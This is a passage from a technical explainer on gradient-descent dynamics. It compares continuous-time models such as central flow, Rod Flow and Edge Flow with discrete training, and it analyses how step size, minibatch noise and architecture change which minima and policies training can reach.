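The derivation is informal, so the case for it rests on experiments. Cohen and colleagues tested six architectures: a convolutional network, a residual network, a vision transformer, a recurrent network (LSTM), a sequence transformer and Mamba, a more recent sequence model. They trained each on part of CIFAR-10 or on a synthetic sorting task, with two kinds of loss. They derived central flows for gradient descent and for two adaptive optimisers, which rescale their own steps. In most settings the optimiser stayed close to its central flow, and far closer than to the ordinary flow. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations, the smoothed loss curve and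 the network's outputs on individual examples. Gradient flow took a different path through both policy space and parameter space.

The central flow matches real training less closely as the step size grows, and at very large steps real training sometimes diverges suddenly while the central flow never does. Large spikes can also make real training depart from the central flow. The match is often worse with ReLUs, because the derivation needs a smooth loss, and it is less reliable for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, than for squared error. All the experiments used small networks and the whole training set at every step. Cohen and colleagues expect the results to hold at larger scale, since others have seen the edge of stability there too, but the central flow requires too much computation to test this on large networks.

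### Other continuous models

An older approach adds a correction to gradient flow so that it passes closer to the discrete steps. To first order in the step size, the corrected equation is

dθ/dt = −∇L − (η/2)H∇L

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. This is the same as gradient flow on the loss plus η/4 times the squared length of the gradient, a form that Barrett and Dherin (2021) made well known. In the one-weight example at step size 0.05, the corrected flow multiplies x by 0.535 per step, which is closer to descent's 0.5 than the plain flow's 0.607. At step size 0.19, it multiplies x by 0.025, which is further from descent's −0.9 than the plain flow's 0.150.

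Adding more correction terms does not help. Regis and Chewi show that for a single weight with curvature S and step size η, the full series of corrections adds up to log(1 − ηS) and converges only if ηS is less than 1. Beyond that point the steps alternate in sign, which no equation of this kind can reproduce with a real-valued weight. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* avoids the problem by letting the weights be complex numbers. Cohen and colleagues report that the resulting flow can represent oscillations but does not track the long-term path at the edge of stability. They also tested Barrett and Dherin's correction on neural networks and found that it helped a little below the edge of stability but failed at the edge.

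Regis and Chewi's Rod Flow model treats two consecutive settings of the weights as the ends of a rod. The rod's centre moves according to the average of the gradients at its two ends, plus a small correction. A second equation tracks the square of the rod's length, which can change smoothly even when the weights jump from side to side. For a single weight with constant curvature, the rod grows exactly when the curvature exceeds 2/η. In the one-weight example at step size 0.21, Rod Flow predicts that the rod's squared length grows by a factor of 1.23 per step, and the true factor is 1.21.

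The models behave differently on the loss √(1 + x²y²), whose minima are the points on the two axes. A minimum on the y-axis is sharper the further it is from the origin. Gradient flow goes to a nearby minimum however sharp it is. Gradient descent bounces across the axis and moves towards the origin until the sharpness is around 2/η, where η is the step size. Rod Flow reproduces this closely, while the central flow follows the boundary of the stable region and so lies a little to one side of the averaged steps. On a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer, Rod Flow and the central flow both stayed orders of magnitude closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. Rod Flow did better than the central flow on the convolutional network and somewhat worse on the other two.

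Regis and Chewi started all the flows in those network tests only after descent had settled at the edge of stability. This matters because when Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, ran Rod Flow from the beginning of training on a small network, its sharpness rose past the threshold just as under gradient flow. The rod lengthens in response to the gradients at its ends, and before the oscillation starts, those gradients are mostly the gradient at the centre. Crossing the threshold therefore does not trigger the exponential growth that real descent shows.

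Marion's own model builds in that growth. Its centre moves with the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, its direction turns towards the direction of greatest curvature, and the size of the oscillation obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

In Edge Flow, the oscillation grows when the sharpness is above the threshold 2/η and shrinks when it is below, so the sharpness settles near 2/η without an imposed constraint. Because the oscillation takes time to grow, the sharpness first overshoots the threshold and then swings around it with decreasing amplitude. Edge Flow reproduced this pattern in tests on convolutional, residual and vision transformer networks, though the timing of the swings was somewhat off, which Marion attributes to the numerical method. The central flow does not reproduce the pattern, because it holds the sharpness at the threshold.

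Marion also used Edge Flow to study the spikes in the loss that occur when a run first reaches the threshold. With finer steps for the centre, the spikes disappeared but the sharpness still stabilised. This finer version also trained stably at a step size of 0.4, where gradient descent diverged. This suggests that the spikes come from the coarseness of the steps and are not needed to limit sharpness.

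None of the three models has a proven bound on its distance from gradient descent on general networks. The central flow has been tested most broadly and gives the simplest description of where training can go, but Edge Flow is better for modeling the moments just after a run reaches the threshold.

### The two-weight example with large steps

In the two-weight example, with loss L = (aw − 1)²/2, one step of gradient descent replaces a by a − η(aw − 1)w and w by w − η(aw − 1)a. If we square both and subtract, the terms proportional to η cancel, which is why the flow conserves a² − w². The terms in η² remain, and each step multiplies the difference:

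a² − w² → [1 − η²(aw − 1)²] · (a² − w²)

Small steps change the difference only slightly. A fixed stretch of time contains about 1/η steps, and each has an effect of order η², so the total change is of order η. Starting from (2, 0.1), a run with step size 0.01 reduces the difference from 3.99 to 3.987, and a run with step size 0.1 reduces it to 3.95. By the same expansion, each step changes a hidden ReLU neuron's conserved quantity by η²(‖g_out‖² − ‖g_in‖²), where g_out and g_in are the gradients for its outgoing and incoming weights. At the edge of stability, oscillation keeps the gradients large, so these changes can keep accumulating.

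At step size 0.6, the run from (2, 0.1) looks completely different from the flow:

| Step | a | w | aw | Loss | a² − w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 3.990 |
| 1 | 2.048 | 1.060 | 2.171 | 0.685 | 3.071 |
| 2 | 1.303 | −0.379 | −0.494 | 1.116 | 1.555 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.789 | 0.761 | 0.029 | 0.306 |
| 4 | 1.077 | 0.928 | 0.999 | < 0.001 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 1.078 | 0.928 | 1.000 | < 0.001 | 0.300 |

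The flow from (2, 0.1) ends at the minimum (2.06, 0.49). The sharpness at a minimum is a² + w², which is 4.46 there. This is above the threshold of 3.33 for a step size of 0.6, so gradient descent that comes near this minimum moves away from it. Only minima with |a| between about 0.58 and 1.73 are stable at this step size. The run settles at one of them, near (1.08, 0.93), which the flow from the same start can never reach.

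The run does two other things that are impossible under gradient flow. It leaves the positive quadrant at the second step, and its loss more than triples before it falls.

With a slightly larger step size of 0.7, the run from (2, 0.1) converges to about (−1.01, −0.99). The loss barrier and the conserved difference both kept the flow out of this side of the plane. With a step size of 0.9, the run diverges.

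All the runs that converge end with the same policy, "return the input", so a claim about the final policy still holds even though the claims about weights fail. But the policies differ during training. Under the flow, the product aw rises steadily from 0.2 to 1, while at step size 0.6 it jumps to 2.17 and then drops to −0.49.

This run resembles what Lewkowycz and colleagues (2020) call a catapult, a single large oscillation that throws the weights into a flatter region. It differs from the edge of stability because it starts above the threshold of 3.33, with a sharpness of 4.09 at (2, 0.1), and ends far below it, at 2.02. The two-weight example is the smallest case of matrix factorisation, where Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that such a gap is common, whereas neural networks tend to finish just below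 the threshold.

Starting at (1.7, 0.1) allows a fairer comparison with the central flow, since the sharpness there is 3.03. From this start, gradient flow ends at (1.79, 0.56), where the sharpness is 3.51. The central flow stops at the edge of the stable region, at (1.73, 0.58), and descent with step size 0.6 ends at (1.42, 0.70). The central flow correctly predicts that descent will end at a flatter minimum than gradient flow does, but it underestimates how much flatter, because a run of only a few large steps has no meaningful average path.

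### A network that needs large steps

In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2023), Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues analyse simplified two-layer ReLU networks and find that gradient descent learns threshold-like neurons only if the step size is large enough. A threshold-like neuron has a negative bias, so it outputs zero until its input exceeds some positive level.

The third-order effect suggests why large steps help. A neuron with input z, bias b and outgoing weight a outputs a·max(0, z + b). With a squared-error loss, the curvature in a is the average of max(0, z + b)² over the training inputs. This average falls as b becomes more negative. If the steps are large enough that the weight a oscillates, the oscillation lowers the curvature by pushing b down.

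Unlike the two-weight runs, this example concerns policies as well as weights. A network whose neurons respond to every positive input generally computes a different function from one whose neurons respond only to large inputs. A proof that gradient flow never reaches the second kind of network would therefore not show that training with ordinary step sizes avoids it.

### Which claims survive under the central flow

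Claims based on conserved quantities fail once a run reaches the edge of stability. Rescaling a neuron leaves the loss unchanged but changes the sharpness, so the sharpness term in the central flow breaks the symmetry behind the conservation law. In the valley of the two-weight example, this term makes a² − w² decay at the rate 2σ². The exact formula for one step of gradient descent gives the same rate when the sharpness is 2/η and the oscillation is small. While the sharpness stays below 2/η, the quantities are still approximately conserved, with an error of order η over a fixed time.

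The conclusion that almost every start misses any given minimum also fails under the central flow. In the two-weight example with step size 0.6, every start in a small patch around (1.7, 0.1) ends at (1.73, 0.58), because the paths meet the boundary of the stable region at different places and then slide along it to the same point. Since paths can merge at the boundary, they can no longer be traced back uniquely, which the argument that almost every start avoids saddles relied on. Lee and colleagues' theorem for gradient descent can't replace that argument here, because it requires a step size below 1 divided by the largest curvature, and at the edge of stability the step size is about twice that.

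Loss barriers are more reliable. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the central flow, so the flow still cannot cross a barrier higher than the starting loss. Gradient descent oscillates around this path, and its average loss is higher by the total variance of the oscillation divided by η. A barrier is therefore good evidence that descent will stay on one side only if the barrier is high compared with the spikes in the loss. To check whether the central flow can cross other surfaces, one has to repeat Nagumo's test with the sharpness term included. The positive quadrant of the two-weight example passes this test, so the central flow never leaves it, but gradient descent with step size 0.6 did leave it.

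If a minimum is too sharp for the step size, the claim that training reaches that particular minimum fails, but the claim that training reaches some good minimum can still hold, provided that the stable region contains a good minimum and the path can get to it. In the two-weight example, the flattest minima have a sharpness of 2, so every minimum is unstable for step sizes above 1, even though gradient flow reaches a minimum from almost every starting point.

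The stable region also supports the claim that training at a given step size η does not settle where the sharpness is well above 2/η. Gradient flow could not provide this kind of claim about which regions training avoids. The claim holds only while the step size stays the same. Practitioners often lower the step size towards the end of training, and Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the sharpness then starts to rise again, into regions that training could not reach with the earlier, larger steps.

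## What can minibatch noise reach that gradient flow cannot?

The random errors in SGD's minibatch gradients can carry a run over a loss barrier, push it along a valley of equally good minima, or even hold it at a maximum of the loss. Some of these effects need far more steps than others, and in some kinds of training the noise seems to change little except speed.

### Small steps over a fixed time

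Suppose the training set in the one-weight example has two data points, with losses 5(x − 0.1)² and 5(x + 0.1)². Their average is 5x² plus a constant, so the flow goes to zero as before. SGD that picks one data point at random at each step uses the gradient 10x − 1 or 10x + 1, and it never settles. After many steps, its typical distance from zero is about 0.058 at step size 0.05 and 0.016 at step size 0.005. The weight x is negative about half the time, which never happens under the flow from x = 1.

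The typical distance from the flow shrinks roughly as the square root of the step size η. Fontaine, De Bortoli and Durmus (2020) note a more general version of this result in *Convergence rates and approximation results for SGD and its continuous-time counterpart*. For losses with sufficiently smooth gradients, SGD stays within a distance of order √η of the flow over a fixed time. Reducing this distance to order η requires the batch size to grow in proportion to 1/η.

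Averages over many runs converge faster. Ankirchner and Perko (2024) show in *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the expected value of a smooth quantity, such as the loss, differs from its value under the flow by an amount of order η.

Both results fix the length of time first and then shrink the steps, and their constants depend on that length. In practice, developers fix the step size and then train for a long time. Suppose an unusual sequence of minibatches would carry a run out of a region, and has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each unit of time. We can ignore that chance over 10 units, but over 10 million the sequence is almost certain to occur. A smaller step size makes the sequence rarer, so the results for a fixed time are correct, but they do not rule out escape during a long run at the step size the developer uses.

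### Gradient flow with noise added

To study longer runs, theorists add the noise to the equation. Let Σ(θ) be the covariance matrix of the minibatch gradient, which records how strongly it varies in each direction. The standard model is the stochastic differential equation (SDE)

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √η · Σ(θ)^(1/2) dW

Here W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose increments over separate intervals are independent and have variance equal to the length of the interval. One step of SGD adds a random displacement with covariance η²Σ. A unit of time contains 1/η steps, so the displacements add up to a covariance of ηΣ, which gives the factor √η and goes to zero with the step size.

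*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that this is a weak approximation of SGD. A weak approximation matches the distribution of outcomes across runs but need not match any single run. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) defines the approximation as having order α if, up to a fixed time, the expected value of every suitable test function differs between the two processes by at most a constant times η^α.

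The SDE above and plain gradient flow both approximate SGD to order 1. Ankirchner and Perko point out that the noise term improves only the constant in the error. They calculate these constants for linear regression and find that the SDE is more accurate than gradient flow unless the batch is large. The batch size at which gradient flow becomes the better model rises with the time SGD spends fluctuating around the minimum, so the noise term helps more in longer runs.

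These theorems guarantee little at practical step sizes, and simulating the SDE directly would require the full gradient and the noise covariance at every tiny step. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a test that needs less computation. Their algorithm takes steps of size η/l and combines two independent minibatch gradients at each step, with weights (1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2. The weights sum to 1, so the average gradient stays the same. Their squares sum to l, so the noise covariance grows by a factor of l, which compensates for the smaller steps. The algorithm is ordinary SGD when l = 1 and converges to the SDE for the original η as l grows.

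They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 this way. With batches of 128 and a step size of 0.8, the validation accuracy followed nearly the same curve for all values of l, so the SDE described SGD well. They then made both the batch and the step size eight times larger. This change leaves the SDE the same, because the noise covariance is inversely proportional to the batch size and only the product ηΣ enters the equation. But SGD followed a different curve from the SDE.

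The SDE fails there because it includes the noise of SGD but not its finite steps. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for networks trained with weight decay whose output does not depend on the overall scale of their weights, which is roughly true of networks with normalisation layers. If the SDE and SGD agree within a factor of √2 on the long-run averages of the squared weight norm, the squared gradient norm and the total noise variance, then the average noise variance under SGD must be at least as large as the average squared gradient norm. Large batches reduce the noise, so they can violate this condition, and the effects of finite steps then dominate.

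### Escape over a loss barrier

Noise can push a run uphill, over barriers that gradient flow cannot cross. The classic calculation assumes noise that is Gaussian and has the same variance σ² in every direction and at every setting of the weights. The expected time to cross a barrier of height ΔL then grows as

exp(2ΔL / (ησ²))

With a barrier of 0.05 and a variance of 1, this factor is about 22,000 at step size 0.01 and about 5 × 10⁸ at step size 0.005, because halving the step size squares it. A modest change in step size, batch size or barrier height can therefore determine whether SGD crosses a barrier in a realistic run.

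Real minibatch noise violates every part of the assumption. Its variance changes from place to place, so in one dimension the exponent becomes the integral of 2L′/(ησ²) along the climb. If two equally deep minima lie on either side of a barrier, SGD spends more time in the one with weaker noise, because that minimum is harder to leave.

Minibatch noise is also bounded when the training set is finite, and this can make a barrier impassable. Take the loss y⁴/4 − y²/2, which has minima at 1 and −1 and a barrier of height 0.25 between them. Suppose there are two examples, whose gradients differ from the average by +0.3 and −0.3. The steepest slope on the way up the barrier is 0.385, so near that point a step on either example moves the run back down. At step size 0.1, a run that starts at y = 1 never falls below 0.78. The SDE with the same variance predicts that the run will eventually cross,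 though the expected time includes an exponential factor of about 10²⁴. As Latz explains, this kind of discrepancy arises because the SDE represents infinitely many switches between examples in any stretch of time, whereas SGD makes only finitely many.

The example also shows how to prove that SGD stays in a region and so avoids everything outside it. Nagumo's test has to hold for each minibatch's gradient, and the steps have to be small enough that no step jumps out of the region. If the test holds only for the average gradient, an unlucky run of minibatches may still carry the weights across the boundary.

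*What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) studies SGD itself instead of the SDE, using large-deviation theory, the mathematics of very unlikely sequences of random events. It shows that the fraction of time SGD spends in each region resembles the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature. Here the step size acts as the temperature, and the energy depends on the noise as well as the loss, so the region SGD visits most need not contain the global minimum.

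A second paper by Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025), gives matching upper and lower bounds on the time SGD takes to reach a global minimum. Both bounds depend mainly on the hardest set of obstacles that the run may have to cross. How hard an obstacle is to cross depends on how steeply the loss rises and how much noise there is to push SGD over it.

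These results describe the noise much more realistically than the idealised model, but they keep the exponential dependence on 1/η. They support the claim that SGD can eventually reach regions behind a barrier, but give no reason to expect this within an ordinary training run unless the barrier is low compared with the step size times the noise variance.

### Drift along a valley of minima

Noise can move a run much faster along a valley, where there is no barrier to climb. We can add label noise of plus or minus 0.5 to the two-weight example by replacing its single training example with two that both have input 1 and have desired outputs 1.5 and 0.5. The average loss is (aw − 1)²/2 plus a constant, so the flow from (2, 0.1) still ends at (2.06, 0.49) and conserves a² − w².

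SGD that uses one example at a time has an error of r = aw − 1.5 or r = aw − 0.5. The calculation from the previous section applies to each step, so

a² − w² → (1 − η²r²)(a² − w²)

For full-batch descent, which uses both examples at every step, the average error goes to zero as the run approaches the valley, and the difference stops changing. For SGD, the error on the single example used at each step does not go to zero, because no setting of the weights fits both examples. At aw = 1 this error is 0.5 in absolute value. With a step size of 0.1, each step then multiplies the difference by 0.9975, which halves it roughly every 280 steps. Fluctuations of aw around 1 make the errors a little larger and shorten the halving time to about 215 to 250 steps. After 2,000 steps the difference has fallen from 3.99 to around 0.015, and the run hovers near (1, 1), which the flow from this start cannot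 approach.

The conservation law holds for every training set, and therefore for every minibatch, so noise alone does not break it. The law fails because training takes finite steps, and the noise keeps each step large enough to change the conserved quantity noticeably.

Movement across the valley pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, as it does at the edge of stability. But here the noise causes the movement, so the effect does not need a sharpness near 2/η. Label noise of 0.5 at step size 0.1 produces a variance σ² of about 0.0125 across the valley. The decay rate of 2σ² from the previous section is then 0.025 per unit of time, or 0.0025 per step, which matches the direct calculation.

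All the minima in the two-weight example give the same policy. With more weights than the data can determine, the drift can change the policy too. Consider a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron for each, and suppose the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron start out equal. They stay equal at every step, so we can write both as u₁ for the first neuron and u₂ for the second. The output is u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂. Train it on the input (1, 2), with desired outputs of 2.5 and 1.5 in the two examples. One step of SGD with error r gives

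u₁ → (1 − ηr)u₁,  u₂ → (1 − 2ηr)u₂

Gradient flow conserves the ratio u₂/u₁². Each step of SGD multiplies this ratio by 1 − (ηr/(1 − ηr))², which is less than 1 whether r is positive or negative. Since the network has to keep its average output near 2, u₁ cannot grow without limit, and so u₂ must go to zero. If all the weights start at 0.5, the two procedures arrive at different policies:

| Training | Output formula | Input (1, 2) | Input (1, 0) | Input (0, 1) |
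|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.44x₁ + 0.78x₂ | 2 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| SGD, step size 0.1, after 2,000 steps | about 2x₁ | about 2 | about 2 | about 0 |

Both policies fit the training input equally well on average. They disagree about inputs that the training set does not contain.

### Collapse into an invariant set

The settings with u₂ = 0 form an invariant set. If both weights of a neuron are zero, their gradients are zero for every example, so no minibatch can change them. Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights also stay identical, because they receive identical gradients. Gradient flow that starts outside such a set cannot enter it in finite time. In this example, gradient flow does not approach the set either, while SGD approaches it at an exponential rate.

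Chen and colleagues (2023) call this stochastic collapse. They show that whether SGD approaches an invariant set depends on how strong the noise is relative to the curvature of the loss around the set. They also report vanished or redundant neurons in trained deep networks, which suggests that SGD often reduces a network to a simpler subnetwork.

A calculation with one weight shows when minibatch noise can draw SGD to a set that gradient flow leaves. Near an invariant set at u = 0, each minibatch has its own curvature h, and a step multiplies u by 1 − ηh. Suppose the average curvature is −μ, so that the flow moves away from the set, and let v be the variance of the curvature across minibatches. Because the factors multiply, the long-run behaviour depends on the average logarithm of the factor, which for small steps is about η(μ − ηv/2). SGD approaches the set when ηv/2 is greater than μ.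 The noise must also vanish at the set, or it would keep pushing u away from 0.

Collapse can support or undermine a practical avoid claim. It can keep training away from policies that require the lost neuron, but it can also bring training to simple policies that the flow would have missed. The collapsed weights are tiny but not exactly zero, so they can grow back exponentially if a developer changes the training data so that the neuron becomes useful. The delay before they do depends on the logarithm of their size, as at a saddle. Computer arithmetic can make the collapse permanent by rounding the weights to zero.

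### Convergence to a local maximum

If the noise is strong enough, SGD can converge to a local maximum of the loss. For instance, two training examples with losses 2u² + u⁴/4 and −3u² + u⁴/4 have an average loss of u⁴/4 − u²/2, which has a local maximum at 0 and minima at 1 and −1. Gradient flow converges to one of the minima from every starting point except 0.

With a step size of 0.1 and u close to 0, a step on the first example multiplies u by 0.6 and a step on the second multiplies it by 1.6. The average of the two factors is 1.1, which is why full-batch gradient descent moves away from the maximum. Under SGD, one step on each example multiplies u by 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96, and over a long run SGD picks the two examples about equally often, so u shrinks. Further from 0, the u⁴ terms make the factors smaller. SGD therefore converges to the maximum with probability one from any start between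 −2 and 2.

In this example, when the step size is below 1/12 (about 0.083), the product of the two factors is greater than 1, so the result reverses and agrees with gradient flow. This threshold cannot be determined from the average loss.

Ziyin and colleagues constructed losses and data on which SGD converges to local maxima in this way, and others on which it tends to converge to sharp minima rather than flat ones. These worst cases do not show that the behaviour is common in practice, but they rule out a general theorem that SGD with a constant step size avoids maxima and saddles from almost every starting point.

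Such theorems exist for other conditions. Azizian and colleagues cite work showing that SGD avoids saddle points with probability one, but explain that the situation is very different with a constant step size. In the example above, if a schedule gradually reduced the step size to zero, u would grow again once the step size fell below 1/12.

### When noise at a good minimum disappears

If some setting of the weights fits every example exactly, every minibatch gradient is zero there, so the noise disappears and SGD can converge to a single point. Lugosi and Nualart (2024), in *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent*, prove for the SDE that a run that starts close enough to such a minimum, with a small enough noise parameter, converges to a zero-loss minimum with positive probability. The proof requires conditions on how the noise and the gradient compare with the loss near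 the start. They verify these conditions for deep linear networks, where a suitable start and a small enough step size bring the probability as close to one as desired. They expect similar behaviour in nonlinear networks but have not checked the conditions for them.

This limits both escape and drift. The original two-weight case has a single consistent training example, so SGD is just gradient descent, and a² − w² stops changing once the run reaches the valley. The noise also vanishes when a network fits all its training data perfectly. It persists if labels contradict each other, inputs are randomly altered, or the network is too small to fit everything.

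### Evidence that noise changes little

Several experiments suggest that noise matters less than these mechanisms might imply. Vyas and colleagues (2023) studied single-pass training, in which the network sees each example only once, on image and language data. They found that small batches reduced the computation needed for training but gave no advantage in what the network learned. They describe SGD in this setting as taking noisy steps along the path of noiseless gradient descent, and they support this with evidence from both the loss and the networks' outputs.

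A second group of experiments concerns the direction of the noise. Gur-Ari and Roberts (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, observed that during SGD the gradient lies mostly in the few directions where the loss curves most strongly, about as many as there are classes in the data. They suggested from this that learning may happen in those directions. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the idea by removing part of each update. When they kept only the part in the high-curvature directions, the training loss stopped falling and slowly rose. When they instead removed that part, which was most of the update, the loss fell as fast as before.

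They tested a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer, each on a small dataset. They switched to the modified updates partway through training, when the convolutional network had reached about 53% training accuracy and the transformer about 69%, so the result isn't limited to the end of training. When they switched from SGD to full-batch descent at small step sizes, the gradient immediately stopped pointing in the high-curvature directions, but the two methods' paths stayed close together.

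Their explanation uses the loss (1000x² + y²)/2, a long valley with steep sides. The noise repeatedly pushes the weights slightly up the sides, where the downhill direction points almost straight back to the floor. At (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5). Most of each update therefore corrects the noise of earlier updates, and the small remainder moves the weights down the valley. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, prove that, for quadratic losses with sufficiently uneven curvature, a range of step sizes lowers the loss along the flat directions while raising it along the steep ones.

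Later experiments broadly agree. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) finds the same pattern when several machines train separately and periodically average their weights. *BSFA* (2025) scales the steep and flat parts of the update separately and finds that the steep part mainly affects stability, while the flat part determines the speed of training. But *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that training with only the flat part from the start often diverges at larger step sizes. The steep part is therefore useful, even if it does not reduce the loss by itself.

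This is good evidence that noise in the steep directions does not drive the fall in the training loss, but weaker evidence about where the weights end up. In the two-weight example with label noise, each update in the valley points straight across it, along the steepest direction. Removing the component in that direction would stop the drift from (2.06, 0.49) towards (1, 1) but leave the average loss about the same, so the change would not show up in an experiment that measures only the training loss.

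Li and colleagues report a case where noise did affect the final policy. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with the same step sizes and number of steps. Full-batch descent reached a test accuracy of 75.5%, and SGD with batches of 125 reached 89.4%. Full-batch descent with added Gaussian noise of the same covariance as SGD's noise reached 89.3%, so the advantage came from the size and direction of the noise rather than its exact distribution. SGD went through the same images dozens of times, unlike in the single-pass experiments.

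### Carrying results from the flow to SGD

A theorem can sometimes transfer a reach claim from the flow to SGD even if the two take different paths. Sekhari, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *From Gradient Flow on Population Loss to Learning with Stochastic Gradient Descent*, do this with a potential, a function Φ of the weights that measures how much work remains. Suppose the lowest possible loss is zero and Φ is never negative. In the simplest case, they require

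∇Φ · ∇L ≥ L

so that Φ falls along the flow at a rate of at least L. Since the loss never rises and Φ cannot fall below zero, the loss at time t is at most Φ(θ(0))/t. They also prove a converse: if the flow is known to reach zero loss at a suitable rate, one can construct such a potential by adding up the guaranteed loss over all future time.

For SGD, the same potential falls by at least ηL in an average step, apart from an error of order η² that depends on the curvature of Φ and on the size of the minibatch gradients. If that error is at most η²K, adding up T steps bounds the average loss by

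Φ(θ(0))/(ηT) + ηK

A step size proportional to 1/√T makes both terms of order 1/√T. The full theorem allows the gradient and the noise to grow with the loss, and the curvature of Φ to grow with Φ, within limits. Under these conditions, a setting picked at random from the run has a loss of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 0.7.

Some form of these extra conditions is necessary, because the flow's success alone does not guarantee that practical training succeeds. For any number of steps T, Sekhari and colleagues construct a convex loss on which gradient descent with any step size fails to bring the loss below 0.1 within T steps. From the same start, within distance 1 of the minimum, the flow brings the loss below 1/(2t) by time t.

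They apply the theorem to two nonconvex problems: recovering a vector from measurements without their signs, and finding the square root of a matrix. They leave deep networks to future work. The theorem also concerns only the level of the loss, so it could transfer the claim that training finds some good minimum, but not the claim that training ends at (2.06, 0.49). Nor does it support a claim that training avoids a low-loss policy.

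### What separates the cases where noise matters

If the step size becomes ten times smaller, progress along the flow takes ten times as many steps, but the label-noise drift takes a hundred times as many, because each step changes a² − w² by a fraction of order η². For the barrier of 0.05 with variance 1, reducing the step size from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the exponential factor in the crossing time from 22,000 to about 10⁴³. In a long run with moderately small steps, drift is therefore a far more plausible way for noise to change the outcome than climbing high barriers.

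Developers usually change the step size during training, so the total drift depends on the whole schedule. In the two-weight example, the logarithm of a² − w² falls by approximately the sum of η²r² over all steps. A run drifts little if it spends most of its steps at a low step size or if its errors become small early. Larger batches also reduce the drift, because averaging over B independently chosen examples divides the variance of the label noise by B.

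The effect of noise also depends on whether the loss determines the policy. Where only one policy has low loss, noise can delay training or make it fluctuate, but a run that reaches low loss must end near that policy. Single-pass training is closer to this case, because every step uses new examples and the network cannot reach low loss by memorising old ones. With a small training set and many passes, many policies fit equally well, and a weak push from the noise can determine which one training reaches. This probably explains much of why Vyas and colleagues' results differ from Li and colleagues', though the two studies also used different networks, data and step sizes.

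Even in single-pass training, the average loss puts little or no constraint on the policy for inputs that the data rarely or never contain, such as (1, 0) in the two-neuron example. Networks trained with and without noise may therefore behave differently on those inputs even if their average loss is the same.

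## How do architecture and optimiser change the regions that training can reach?

How a network behaves on inputs missing from its training data depends on its architecture, which determines how changes in the weights change the outputs, and on the optimiser, which determines how the weights move. Either can make a policy impossible to reach, or too slow to reach in any practical training run.

### What a flow in policy space leaves out

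Suppose we draw the flow directly in policy space. Let f be the list of the network's outputs on the training inputs, and let each output move straight downhill on the loss:

df/dt = −∂L/∂f

If gradient flow acts directly on the outputs, without a network, and the loss is half the squared error summed over the training outputs, every error shrinks as e^(−t). This model therefore predicts that training fits any targets, all at the same speed. It also predicts that training never changes the output on an input outside the training set, because the loss does not depend on that output.

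In real training, only the weights move freely. Let J be the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss in the weights is Jᵀ · ∂L/∂f, and a small change in the weights changes the outputs by J times that change. Under gradient flow, therefore,

df/dt = J · dθ/dt = −JJᵀ · ∂L/∂f = −K · ∂L/∂f

The matrix K = JJᵀ is the tangent kernel. Its entry for two inputs is the sum, over all weights, of the product of the two outputs' derivatives with respect to each weight. A large entry means the two outputs depend on the same weights, so training on one input also changes the output on the other.

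In the two-weight example, the slopes are w and a, so K = a² + w². K is the square-root term in the earlier equation for the product aw. It is zero at a = w = 0, so a run that starts there never moves.

K can also rule out some combinations of changes to the outputs. Suppose a network has a single weight w and returns wx. Its output for x = 2 is always twice its output for x = 1, so training cannot raise one of these outputs and lower the other, whatever the targets.

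### Two outputs that learn at different speeds

Suppose a network has two outputs, f₁ = θ₁ and f₂ = 0.0316·θ₂. K is then diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.0316², or about 0.001. If both outputs start at 0 and have the target 1, their errors at time t are e^(−t) and about e^(−0.001t).

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halve the error | 0.69 | 693 |
| Time to reduce the error to 1% | 4.6 | 4,605 |
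| Error left at time 10 | 0.005% | 99% |

The flow in policy space would bring both outputs within 1% of their targets in 4.6 units of time. Larger steps don't solve the problem, because the first output makes the sharpness 1, and gradient descent diverges at step sizes above 2. Even just below that limit, the second output needs about 2,300 steps to get that close. Training therefore fits both outputs if it runs long enough, but 1,000 steps are too few. If the second entry of K were exactly zero, training would never fit both, however long it ran.

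Depth alone can produce such delays. If both weights in the two-weight example start at 0.01, the flow takes 4.6 units of time to bring their product to ½. A chain of three weights, all starting at 0.01, takes about 99. With starting weights of 0.001, the times are 6.9 and 999. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends this pattern to networks with smooth nonlinearities, where the delay depends on how many layers suppress the signal rather than on the total depth.

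### Kernels that stay fixed and kernels that change

The kernel K depends on the weights, so it generally changes during training. If it stays nearly fixed, the network behaves like a linear function of its weights, and we can work out in advance where the flow will end. The change in output on any input is then a linear combination of the kernel's entries between that input and the training inputs. With n training examples and one output, this combination has only n coefficients, so the flow can reach at most an n-dimensional slice of policy space, determined by the starting weights.

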